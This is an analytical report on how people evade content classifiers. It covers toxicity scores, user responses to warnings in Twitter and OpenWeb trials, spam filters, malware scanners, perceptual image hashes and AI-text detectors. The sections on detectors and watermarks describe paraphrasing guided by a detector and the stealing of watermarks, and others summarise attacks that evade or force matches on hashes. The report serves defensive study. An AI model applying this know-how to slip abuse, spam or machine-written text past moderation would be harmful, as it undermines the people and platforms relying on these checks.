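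The site would have to use scores without the noise for its own decisions. If it used noisy scores, with a threshold of 0.7 and normally distributed noise, an abusive comment with a true score of 0.75 would pass 16 per cent of the time, and a writer who submitted it ten times would have an 82 per cent chance of getting it published. An acceptable comment with a true score of 0.65 would be held 16 per cent of the time.

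Operators could look for people who submit many similar texts, but honest users do this too. An attacker ranking 20 words, for instance, sends 21 queries that differ by only one word. Jigsaw published code that gives people feedback as they type, which scores one draft after another, and researchers who test for bias often change a single word in a sentence. Attackers can also hide the pattern by dividing the queries among several accounts. To detect that, operators would have to store and compare texts from different users, and Perspective let its users opt out of having their comments stored.

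A stronger defence is to publish scores from one model and make decisions with another. A disguise that fools the public model must then also fool the private one to work. In the *TextBugger* experiments, disguises developed against a surrogate, or stand-in model, fooled Perspective much less often than disguises guided by Perspective's own scores. Attackers could use the public model as a surrogate, and it would probably be a better one if both models learned from the same comments. Disguises would be less likely to fool both models if a newspaper trained the private one on its own moderators' decisions.

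The newspaper could also hold any comment that either model flagged. This would stop disguises that fool only one of them, but it would also wrongly hold more comments. If each model wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable comments, the two together will flag between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Honest writers would also find the public score less useful, since a comment that looked safe on the score page could still be held. And a persistent troll could still test the private model by posting comments.

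## What commenters do when a classifier warns them

Most people who post comments are not trying to evade a classifier. When they learn that software has flagged a draft, they can delete the insult, disguise it, post the draft unchanged or decide not to post. Two large field experiments, one on Twitter and one on news sites, counted how many people did each.

### The Twitter experiment

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a warning on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks in early 2021. Twitter's BERT-based classifier checked English replies for threats, harassment and personal attacks. The first time it flagged a user's reply, they randomly assigned that user to a group that would see warnings or to a control group. The warning showed the draft again and asked whether the writer wanted to review it before posting. The writer could then edit it, delete it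 or send it unchanged. Nobody saw more than two warnings a day.

People in the warned group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a drop of 6.4 per cent. Overall, both groups sent about 200 replies per person, so the warning didn't discourage people from taking part.

Writers sent 69 per cent of the flagged tweets unchanged, revised 22 per cent and cancelled 9 per cent. The researchers compared the drafts and final versions of 100 revised tweets. Writers had removed a swearword or some other attack in 37 per cent, disguised the offensive word in 18 per cent, for example with asterisks or an emoji, and abbreviated it in 9 per cent. As shares of all flagged tweets, these would be about 8, 4 and 2 per cent.

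| What the writer did | Share of all warned tweets |
|---|---|
| Sent the tweet unchanged | 69% |
| Cancelled it | 9% |
| Removed a swearword or attack | 8% |
| Edited it without changing the offensive part | 5% |
| Disguised the offensive word | 4% |
| Abbreviated the offensive word | 2% |
| Replaced one attack with another | 2% |
| Added an attack | 1% |

About 8 per cent of warned tweets became milder, and about 6 per cent kept the offensive word in a disguised or shortened form. These estimates come from only 100 revisions, so the true figures could easily be anywhere from 6 to 10 per cent for the first and 4 to 8 per cent for the second, and it isn't certain that more people complied than disguised the word. All 100 revisions also came from the first week, when the warning was new. People who saw it repeatedly became more likely to send their tweets unchanged.

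People disguise swearwords out of politeness as well as to evade classifiers. Newspapers print them with asterisks, and a writer who does the same may think they have complied with the warning. Katsaros and colleagues counted these tweets as equally offensive, but didn't report how many the classifier then passed. The 6 per cent therefore measures how often people kept the word and changed its form, and the share that evaded the classifier may be lower.

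Among people who went on to trigger five or more warnings, 11 per cent cancelled their first flagged tweet, the same share as among people who triggered only one. So at least some frequent offenders were willing to hold back an insult, unlike trolls who post only to offend.

### Counting insults with the same classifier

The drop of 6.4 per cent is hard to interpret because Twitter counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the warnings. Suppose two people write the same insult. The one in the control group sends it, and the classifier counts it as offensive. The one in the warned group changes "idiot" to "id!ot" before sending it. If the classifier misses the disguised word, the warning seems to have prevented an insult that readers still saw. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the warning gave only one group a reason to disguise insults.

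The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. The warned group wrote 212,848 flagged tweets, or 1.94 per person. If people disguised or abbreviated 5.9 per cent of these and the classifier missed every one, that would be 0.12 tweets per person, or about 30 per cent of the apparent drop of 0.40. The share would be nearly 40 per cent if the sample of 100 happened to contain unusually few disguises.

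That estimate leaves out tweets that people disguised from the start. Over the six weeks, 4.3 per cent fewer people in the warned group than in the control group wrote a second flagged tweet, and 12.9 per cent fewer wrote a fifth. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that the warnings had made people more careful about what they posted. But some people may just have learned to type the asterisks before pressing "Reply", which would also lower the number of tweets the classifier flagged.

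The researchers also had annotators judge 1,113 tweets that writers had edited after a warning. In 34 per cent of cases, most annotators found the edited tweet inoffensive. These tweets made up about 7 per cent of all warned tweets. Before the experiment, annotators had judged in the same way a sample of flagged tweets that nobody had been asked to revise, and had found 5 per cent inoffensive. If 5 per cent of the edited tweets were also inoffensive before editing, editing made only about 6 per cent of all warned tweets inoffensive. The annotators didn't see the original drafts, so they couldn't say whether the other edited tweets had become milder.

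This check covered only the edited tweets. To test the 6.4 per cent figure itself, people would have to judge random samples of replies from both groups without knowing which group each came from. Only about 3 per cent of replies counted as offensive, so the researchers would have needed roughly 80,000 from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of this size. Reading just the edited tweets that the classifier no longer flagged, and counting how many were still abusive, would take much less work.

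Other people's replies give some evidence of a real improvement. Of the replies to the control group's flagged tweets, 3.1 per cent were offensive, compared with 2.9 per cent for the warned group. These repliers were not in the experiment and saw no warnings, so they had no new reason to disguise what they wrote. The difference is small, and some repliers may have copied a disguised swearword from the tweet they were answering, but the result suggests that the warned group's tweets had become a little less provocative.

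### The OpenWeb trial

OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers, announced a trial of its own warning system in *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020). The trial began in May 2020 and covered about 400,000 comments by 50,000 users on sites including AOL, Newsweek and Sky Sports. OpenWeb's moderation system, which uses Perspective, checked each comment. When the system was going to reject a comment or send it for review, half of the users first got a message asking them to take another look.

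Simon reports in *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* that 34 per cent of the users who saw the message edited their comment, 36 per cent posted it anyway and 12 per cent left. The other 18 per cent tried to post the comment again by refreshing the page or submitting it as a reply to someone else's comment.

Far fewer people posted their flagged comments unchanged on OpenWeb sites than on Twitter, where 69 per cent did. One likely reason is that Twitter users could still post a flagged tweet, while an unchanged comment on an OpenWeb site faced rejection or review. The two trials also used different classifiers and messages, so we can't tell how much of the gap this difference explains. But the threat of rejection gives people a reason to disguise an insult as well as to delete it.

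Of the users who edited their comments, 54 per cent produced a version that the system published or sent to a moderator instead of rejecting. That is about 18 per cent of everyone who saw the message. But that figure includes successful disguises as well as sincere corrections. Simon's examples include a writer who sincerely corrected "crap" to "stuff" and another who put spaces between the letters of "Bstrd" to trick the system. "Bstrd" was already a disguise, and the writer learned from the warning that it hadn't worked.

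OpenWeb allowed only one revision per comment, to deter people from gaming the system. The 18 per cent who reposted were in effect seeking another try, although some may have thought the page had malfunctioned. The site had a record of these attempts, unlike tests on a public score page. OpenWeb says the data helped it detect trolls faster, and it lets publishers suspend people who repeatedly try to post a rejected comment.

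OpenWeb also reports that its system approved 2 to 4 per cent more of the comments from the warned group than from the unwarned group. This measure has the same weakness as Twitter's count, since disguised comments that fool the system raise the approval rate. The company was also testing a product it sells, and it kept adjusting the wording of the messages during the trial based on how users responded.

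Some of the edits may have changed comments that were already acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that when Perspective rated a comment 90 per cent likely to be toxic, only half of their participants agreed. Twitter's annotators, however, agreed with its classifier on 95 per cent of the flagged tweets they checked. If a warning system flags many harmless remarks, a high rate of editing may mean that it is making people reword comments few readers would have minded.

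Later results from OpenWeb were similar. Lang's *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* covers 1.9 million comments that triggered the message on 41 publishers' sites in January 2021. This time 33 per cent of users edited, 30 per cent posted anyway, 21 per cent left and 16 per cent reposted. Of those who edited, 58 per cent got past automatic rejection. Lang doesn't compare these users with a control group, so the figures show only that people still responded in much the same way when more sites used the system.

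Newspapers have tried similar warnings, but the evidence for their effect is weaker. Delgado (2019), in *How El País used AI to make their comments section less toxic*, reports that average toxicity fell by 7 per cent and the number of comments rose by 19 per cent after the Spanish newspaper began using Perspective to warn its readers. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so different news stories or readers could also explain the changes. The Southeast Missourian (2018) began a stricter pilot, which gave commenters feedback before their comments went live and immediately rejected comments that failed the site's guidelines. The newspaper asked people to write in if it had rejected an acceptable comment, which would help it find false positives but not disguised insults that had been accepted.

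### Trials that showed people a score

The Twitter and OpenWeb experiments show what people do after a warning, but not what they would do with a visible score and unlimited attempts. Neither company showed writers a score. OpenWeb limited revisions, and Twitter users could post whatever they liked, so they had little need to find a wording that would pass. Three smaller studies gave people more information.

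Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) compared a plain warning with one that included a score in *Key to Kindness*. They recruited 575 adults in Britain to answer provocative messages in imitations of Twitter and WhatsApp, using a phone keyboard that sent the text to Perspective. When a message scored above 60 per cent, some participants saw only a warning that it "may be considered inappropriate", while others also saw the percentage. A control group saw no warnings.

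The warnings appeared on 203 messages, and people got 125 of them below 60 per cent before sending. On average, scores fell by 0.27 after a warning, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.04 in the control group. Showing the percentage made no detectable difference to how far scores fell or how often people revised. But with only about 100 messages for each type of warning, the study could have missed a modest effect.

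There are two other reasons not to conclude that scores are harmless. Warner and colleagues measured the improvement with Perspective, so they couldn't distinguish a kinder message from one that disguised its insult. The participants were also answering fictional people in a simulation, where an insult would hurt nobody, so they had less reason than a troll to use the score to get one past the classifier.

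In interviews afterwards, one participant recalled trying to write so that the warning wouldn't appear. Another complained that people who had abused him online without using "naughty words" "just got to carry on". Warner and colleagues also worry that a detailed score could turn abuse into a game, with people competing for the highest number. That is a reason to show a warning without the number, although their paper, apparently by mistake, advises designers against such "abstracted" outputs.

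*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) studied real conversations on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. A browser tool called ConvoWizard estimated the risk that a conversation would turn uncivil and updated the estimate every five seconds as the user typed a reply. Its background turned a deeper red if the draft raised the risk and green if the draft calmed a tense conversation, but it showed no number. The shade still gives a writer much of what a score would, because it shows whether each change has helped.

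Some participants revised their replies to clear the warning. "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange," one reported. Another said that a change would seem to improve the reply without any explanation of why. Participants also couldn't tell from the colour whether the new wording was kinder or just less familiar to the model.

In the controlled part of the study, the tool was active for a random half of the discussions each person joined. In tense conversations, people spent 9 per cent longer on their replies when they could see the warnings. The estimated risk tended to fall slightly as they wrote with the tool and to rise slightly without it. Only 14 people completed this part, the effects were small, and the risk estimates came from the same model that controlled the colours.

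Those 14 people were also unlikely to include trolls, because Chang and colleagues gave access only to volunteers with an established history on the forum. They feared that trolls would write comments to trigger the warnings on purpose. Showing scores only to established users is a compromise between keeping them secret and making them public, but a site that does this can't offer newcomers the same feedback.

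*RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence about visible scores because readers judged the results. The paper's tool shows a toxicity score from 0 to 100 that changes as the user types, highlights the words that contribute most to the score, and suggests replacements. Its classifier is a version of BERT trained on comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions.

Fifty people each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor and then four more with the tool. The classifier still flagged 9.9 per cent of the comments edited without the tool, but only 2.4 per cent of those edited with it. Wright and colleagues then recruited 1,458 people to compare pairs of edits of the same comment, without telling them which edit had been made with the tool. These readers were more likely to find a comment toxic if its editor had used the tool. They thought that both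 kinds of edit preserved the original meaning about 60 per cent of the time.

So compared with ordinary editing, the tool improved comments' classifier scores but made the comments seem worse to readers. A site that measured success with the classifier, as Twitter did, would have concluded that the tool reduced toxicity by three-quarters.

One participant tested sentences and found that an affectionate remark about a friend that contained a swearword scored 100 per cent, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2 per cent. Someone who edits until the score is low will therefore remove the swearwords first, and may stop there even if the comment is still cruel.

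The experiment can't isolate the score's effect because the tool also highlighted words and suggested replacements. All participants used the ordinary editor first, so practice or fatigue may have affected their later edits. But they were editing other people's comments for pay and had no reason to keep the insults, so the gap between the classifier's assessments and the readers' arose without anyone trying to create it.

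## Spam filters, malware scanners, image hashes and AI-text detectors

Few people in the trials of warnings had much to gain by fooling the classifier. Spammers and malware writers have profited for decades from fooling filters and scanners, so their record is better evidence of how determined attackers use feedback.

### Spam filters

A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, much as a toxicity classifier learns from rated comments. Spammers have label access to the filter because they can open an account with a mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox.

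Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how much such tests help. In a good-word attack, the spammer adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. As in their ACRE experiments, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on messages labelled by Hotmail users. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages from early May 2004. They set each filter's threshold to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, although some of the blocked mail was probably spam that users had mislabelled.

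One filter used naive Bayes, which weights each word separately by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If a word appears in 1 per cent of spam and 4 per cent of legitimate messages, its weight is ln(1/4), or −1.39. The other used maximum entropy, which here is the same logistic formula as in the word-weight example. It sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

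The maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it relied more on a few strong signs. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that adding words with a total weight of −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. On this scale, the strongest sign of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. The more accurate filter was therefore easier to fool if the spammer could find its strongest words.

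A spammer with no feedback from the filter has to guess which words will help a message get through. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Lowd and Meek did better with words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam, which they found by comparing public text collections with an archive of spam. With the best list for each filter, it took 112 added words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 to get it past maximum entropy. But a spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list was best. The list from Reuters news articles was the best one against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735 words.

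A spammer who can send test queries to the filter can add dictionary words to a message it only just blocks and see which ones get the message through. Lowd and Meek tried a quick search that stopped when it had found enough of these good words, and a thorough search that looked for the strongest ones.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: queries |
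|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Thorough search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

These spammers saw only labels. If they had seen scores, they could have used the k + 1 method to rank all 23,000 words in the dictionary with about 23,000 queries, roughly a third of what the thorough search took. In this experiment, the big gain came from having any feedback at all, and scores would mainly have reduced the number of queries.

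A larger campaign justifies more queries. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but think even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By the same reasoning, a free score page matters more to a troll with a single comment than to a large spammer.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. To test it, they added up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message until it got through. These attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 to 87 per cent for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99 per cent for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on messages altered in the same way, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. But the simulated spammers kept using their old word lists after the retraining. Lowd and Meek assume, and say they hope,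 that an operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* describes how spammers began putting their messages into images in 2005, where filters that read only text could not detect them. Operators responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that reads the text in a picture. Spammers then added visual noise to make the text harder for that software to read, and researchers trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam has declined since, but spammers still devise new tricks.

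Mail providers can judge a message by more than its text. The filters that Lowd and Meek tested already used information from message headers. A provider can also check whether a message really came from the domain it names, how many recipients have reported it, and whether the same server has sent spam before. Building up a trusted domain takes a spammer longer than rewording a message. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them and keep the rate of spam reports below 0.3 per cent.

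A comment site has weaker versions of these signals, such as an account's age and how many of its comments moderators have removed. They help least against an account that has never posted before, which can do harm with a single insult. Spammers are easy to notice because they have to send messages in bulk to make money.

### Malware scanners

VirusTotal is the closest equivalent to Perspective's demonstration page. According to *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018), the Spanish company Hispasec launched the service in 2004 and Google bought it in 2012. Anyone can upload a file, and the site reports which of more than 50 antivirus engines flag it as malicious. The number of engines that flag the file works as a rough score. A malware writer can alter the file, upload it again and see whether the number has fallen.

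In *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues searched 153 million submissions, collected over 102 days from October 2015, to find malware writers who were testing their work. Their program first picked out suspicious accounts from signs such as file names containing "test", files that nobody had uploaded before, and a falling number of detections. It then examined the files. If part of an Android app was less than a day old, for example, the person uploading it had probably made it, because a new app takes time to spread and arouse suspicion.

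The search found 1,623 accounts in 83 countries, which had uploaded 13,855 samples. Not all of the account holders were criminals. One person in Singapore who had used 13 accounts was a security tester studying the engines.

No engine flagged 64 per cent of the samples when their makers first uploaded them. Analysts checked 890 of these and confirmed that all were malicious. The writers of such files could learn from the scan only that they had nothing left to fix. Huang and colleagues found 99 series of uploads in which a later version set off fewer engines than an earlier one, and in 45 of them the number fell to zero. That is a small total, given that a falling number was one of the signs the program looked for. The study is good evidence that malware writers test their work on a public scanner, but weaker evidence that they learned how to evade the engines from the results.

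Malware writers who test a program on a legitimate scanning service also give defenders a copy before it has attacked anyone, because these services share uploaded files with antivirus companies. The upload records can also help researchers trace attackers. Softpedia's *Using info from the service, threat actors can be identified, researcher finds* describes a group that used more than 15 VirusTotal accounts to test over 100 samples in 2012, and a researcher who traced the group's activity through those accounts.

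Sharing files helps only if somebody looks at them. Huang and colleagues rescanned 7,789 samples that no engine had flagged, and within three weeks engines had flagged fewer than 500 of them. *Needles in a Haystack*, by Graziano, Canali and colleagues, found the same neglect at Anubis, a public service that runs suspicious programs in isolation and records what they do. Anubis had received samples from famous targeted attacks, including the Regin spyware, months or even years before anyone discovered the attacks. The researchers' program later found thousands of cases of malware development in the old uploads.

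Criminals pay to keep the files they scan from being shared, so they evidently think sharing hurts them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Scan4you charged hackers for scans and promised not to pass their files on. The service ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users. One user tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million credit and debit card numbers from a retailer.

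Demand for private scanning continued after Scan4you. In May 2025, American and European authorities seized four more sites, including AVCheck.net (The Record, *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*). Undercover investigators had bought services from the sites and linked them to ransomware groups, according to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas.

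Perspective gave attackers similar feedback without this drawback, because its users could opt out of having their comments stored. A scoring service could instead share suspicious series of drafts with the sites that rely on it, but it would also share many honest people's drafts. An unposted insult is also much weaker evidence of bad intent than a working virus.

### Image hashes

Platforms use perceptual hashes to find copies of known illegal pictures, especially pictures of child sexual abuse. A perceptual hash function turns an image into a short string of bits and gives similar strings to images that look alike. The platform compares each upload's hash with a database of hashes, so it doesn't need to store the illegal pictures themselves.

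*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) explains how this works in Apple's NeuralHash. A neural network converts the image into 128 numbers, which define a point in 128-dimensional space. Each of the hash's 96 bits records which side of a different fixed plane the point is on. A resized or compressed copy lands close to the original, so most of its bits stay the same. If 5 of the 96 bits differ, the distance between the hashes is about 5 per cent.

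A system can require identical hashes or accept hashes within a threshold distance of each other. Evasion means altering a picture so that its hash is too far from the original's to match, but it still looks the same to people. A collision is a match between two different pictures, which is a false positive.

The three best-known image hashes differ in how much outsiders can see. Microsoft has kept the design of PhotoDNA secret since 2009 and requires organisations to sign confidentiality agreements to use it. However, what appears to be a working copy leaked in 2021. Meta published the full specification of PDQ in 2019. Apple planned to run NeuralHash on its customers' devices, where it could not stay secret for long.

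*Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) reported that someone had found NeuralHash in an existing version of the iPhone's software less than two weeks after Apple announced its plan. Within hours of the details appearing online, someone else had produced two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version (Tsai, 2021, *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*) and that a second check on its servers would guard against false matches (9to5Mac, *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*). It later withdrew the plan, mainly after criticism over privacy and security.

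#### Evasion with and without the function's internals

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. They could change at least half the bits in the hash of every one of 10,000 test images, usually without much visible damage to the image. Some ordinary edits changed around 30 per cent of the bits, but moderate compression changed only about 2 per cent.

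*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) tested a much more limited attacker, who could see only the hashes, had about 5,000 queries for each of 100 images, and had to keep the distortion below a limit. An attempt succeeded if it changed at least 30 per cent of the hash's bits. The best attacks succeeded on 1 per cent of images with PDQ, 28 per cent with NeuralHash and 92 per cent with PhotoDNA.

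The paper's abstract describes all three functions as robust, which is hard to reconcile with 92 per cent. The function that anyone can read resisted attack best and the secret one worst, so secrecy did not make up for a weaker design. But PDQ's result depends on the limit on queries. An earlier attack that used up to 8 million queries succeeded on 73 per cent of images.

Madden and colleagues also tried flipping a random tenth of the bits in each hash, which reduced the attack's success rate against PhotoDNA from 92 to 27 per cent. But the hash of an exact copy of a known picture then differs from its database entry by about 10 per cent, so the system has to accept looser matches or miss more copies.

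#### Forced and accidental matches

A forced match is a harmless image that somebody has altered to match a hash in the database. It may harm an innocent person who receives it. Struppek and colleagues forced exact NeuralHash matches for 91 per cent of images, using a stand-in database of dog photographs.

In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues altered images so that their PDQ hashes closely matched those of other images, and succeeded with all 30 pairs they tried. For PhotoDNA, they report a success rate of 17 out of 30 in one place and up to 90 per cent in another. They consider PDQ somewhat more robust because the changes to the images were more visible with it.

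Prokos and colleagues also trained a surrogate model to imitate each hash function, and images made to fool the surrogates never fooled the real functions. In the *TextBugger* experiments, some comments disguised to fool surrogates also fooled Perspective. Secrecy may therefore protect hash functions better than toxicity classifiers, although Prokos and colleagues tried only one kind of surrogate.

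This protection ends when the function leaks. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a mathematical description that gave the same results as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to force matches or evade detection nearly every time, in seconds or minutes on a laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use. PhotoDNA had stayed secret for about 12 years before the leak, and another five years passed before anyone published the mathematics.

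During those years, outsiders also had little chance to check how often PhotoDNA made mistakes on its own. In 2023, the European Commission repeated an estimate that false positives occur in no more than 1 in 50 billion cases. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced the figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, but found no explanation of how he arrived at it.

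They ran the leaked code on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, which form about 20.5 billion possible pairs. At a strict threshold, one pair of different pictures matched. At a looser threshold that earlier researchers had also considered safe, 32 pairs matched. If the official estimate refers to pairs, it predicts 0.4 false matches, so one match would be unremarkable, but 32 would be about 80 times the expected number.

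The strict threshold missed 24 per cent of the pictures that should have matched another, and the looser one missed 18 per cent. Some of the missed pictures were photographs of the same person in nearly the same pose, which a copy-detection system could reasonably treat as different pictures.

NeuralHash produced 12 false matches on the same faces, the first after about 70,000 pictures, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need around 280 trillion pictures to produce one. NeuralHash produced no false matches on a set of pictures without people. Apple reproduced the researchers' results. They don't directly refute Apple's 2021 claim that it would wrongly flag any given account less than once in a trillion years of use, because its plan required several matches and a human review before it reported anyone. But the calculation behind such a claim has to account for faces producing false matches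 much more often than other pictures.

Operators can't fix a hash function as quickly as they can retrain a spam filter, because changing the function makes the old database unusable and whoever holds the original pictures has to hash them all again. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents a method meant to strengthen existing neural hashes without retraining them. The method produced no false matches for NeuralHash in a sample of non-matching pairs, but a platform would also need to know how it performs against attackers who expect it.

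Image matching is easier than toxicity scoring in one respect, because the software only has to recognise pictures that people have already judged illegal, whereas a toxicity classifier has to score new sentences. The penalties also differ, since someone whose upload matches may lose an account and face a police investigation. That makes it dangerous to test images on a live platform, but testing them on an extracted copy of the matching function avoids the danger.

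### AI-text detectors and watermarks

An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Many detectors are public websites that show a percentage, so a student can reword an essay until the percentage drops. The student has more freedom to reword than a troll, who has to keep a disguised insult hurtful, because the student can change nearly every sentence and still answer the question.

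In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a detector's feedback helps such rewording evade detection. They had a language model paraphrase AI-written texts, either freely or with guidance from a detector that anyone can download. They then ran the results through other detectors, set to flag 1 per cent of human writing by mistake. Free paraphrasing raised the detection rate by 9 per cent for one detector and 15 per cent for another, while guided paraphrasing lowered the rates by 64 and 99 per cent respectively.

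The attack used the scores of a third detector, so the makers of the two detectors in this comparison could not have prevented it by hiding their own scores. Access to one open detector was enough to carry out the attack, whereas *TextBugger* found that attacks transferred much less between toxicity classifiers.

A watermark adds a signal to AI text that a detector can look for. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a secret key can mark half of the vocabulary as "green" before each word, and the model then favours green words. People who write without the key use green words about half the time, so 200 words of their text should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green words is nearly 6 standard deviations above the average, which almost never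 happens by chance. Rewording the text brings the number back towards 100, and someone with access to the detector's score could see when it had fallen far enough to avoid detection.

In October 2024, Google released the code for its text watermark, SynthID, so other developers can use it with their own keys. In May 2025 it announced SynthID Detector, a website that checks material for Google's own watermarks, but gave access only to early testers and set up a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Restricting access keeps most people from testing their edits against the detector, but it also keeps a student accused by a teacher based on such a tool from checking the result.

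Restricting access to a detector doesn't hide the watermark completely, because traces of it appear in everything the model writes. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent less than $50 on queries to watermarked models and learned enough to remove or forge several watermarks, with an average success rate of over 80 per cent. Their study predates Google's release of SynthID's text code, so their figures don't show how well that watermark would resist such attacks.

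### How the five cases compare

Toxicity scoring combines problems that operators of the other systems mostly face separately. Testing a comment on a public score page is free, as testing a file on VirusTotal is, but it doesn't give defenders a sample. The troll also sees a precise score, which a spammer doesn't. A site that catches the troll usually only blocks the comment or suspends the account. The main advantage of running a toxicity classifier over matching image hashes is that the operator can retrain it without rebuilding a database.

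| Classifier | Cost per attempt | Feedback | Other signals available | Penalty for being caught | Speed of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity scoring | Nothing on a score page; one posted comment on a site | Exact score on the page; a decision or warning on a site | Account history, readers' reports, moderators | Blocked comment or suspended account | Makers can retrain, but Perspective's updates were irregular and often unannounced |
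| Spam filters | One message per test, plus the accounts | Inbox or spam folder | Sender's record, authentication, recipients' reports | Blocked server or domain | Fast, if the provider retrains often |
| Malware scanners | Nothing on public sites; a fee on private ones | Which engines flag the file | The program's behaviour, the uploader's other files | Defenders get the file; possible prosecution | Slow in the rescans by Huang and colleagues |
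| Image hashes | Computing time, once the function is public | The full hash, from which an attacker can calculate distances | Human review, account details | Lost account, possible police investigation | Slow, because a new function needs a new database |
| AI-text detectors | Little or nothing on public sites; approval needed for restricted ones | Usually a percentage | Earlier drafts, a conversation with the writer | Failed assignment or disciplinary action | Makers can retrain detectors, but a new watermark covers only new text |

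## What outside testing has found and who should have access

Outsiders could hardly test PhotoDNA while its design was secret, but Perspective's mistakes became public within months because anyone could type a harmless sentence into its demonstration page and read the score.

### Names, religions and identities

The first testers changed one word at a time, as a troll would, but in sentences that insulted nobody. In August 2017, *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a blog post from the language-technology project ConceptNet, compared names, foods and religions. Around the same time, Wired used Perspective to rank American places by how toxic their commenters were, and Vermont ranked as the most toxic state. Jessamyn West, a Vermont librarian, tried the tool on descriptions of people. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017)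 reports her results and adds more tests.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "Hello, my name is Emily" | 4% |
| "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" | 21% |
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 9% |
| "Let's go get Mexican food" | 29% |
| "Christianity is a major world religion" | 37% |
| "Islam is a major world religion" | 66% |
| "I am a gay black woman" | 87% |
| "I am a black sex worker" | 89% |

A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have held only the last two. But a name or a religion could also push a longer comment over the threshold. In the word-weight example, a name that raises a score from 0.04 to 0.21 has a weight about 1.85 higher than the name it replaces, enough to raise another comment from 0.50 to 0.86. Perspective uses context, so the real effect may have been much smaller. The testers also chose their sentences to expose errors, so their results show that the errors existed but not how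 many real comments they affected.

Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was "still a work in progress" and that it expected false positives. Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, reported that the company was continuing with the tool that September and had announced a new community page. According to ConceptNet, Jigsaw also changed the demonstration page to label low-scoring text "not toxic", which hid some of the differences without changing the model much.

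Jigsaw told ConceptNet that the model's vocabulary included typical white American names but not names like DeShawn, and that the higher scores came from the way the model handled unknown words. This fits what Hosseini and colleagues had seen that February, when most misspelled or random words scored 0.34. Whatever the cause, a commenter called DeShawn still gets the higher score. The page let the post's author find the problem but not its cause. The author had guessed that the cause was word2vec, a published set of word representations, and later withdrew the guess.

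### What Jigsaw's repair achieved

Jigsaw had looked for bias before the launch. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the model did well on its test data, and the team had checked that the raters' labels were accurate. Users still found the false positives. Most of the labels were right, but the sample of comments was unbalanced.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) report that the word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments in a training set of 127,820 Wikipedia comments. About 9.6 per cent of comments in the matching test set were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, roughly 58 per cent of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), so a model could learn from the data to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

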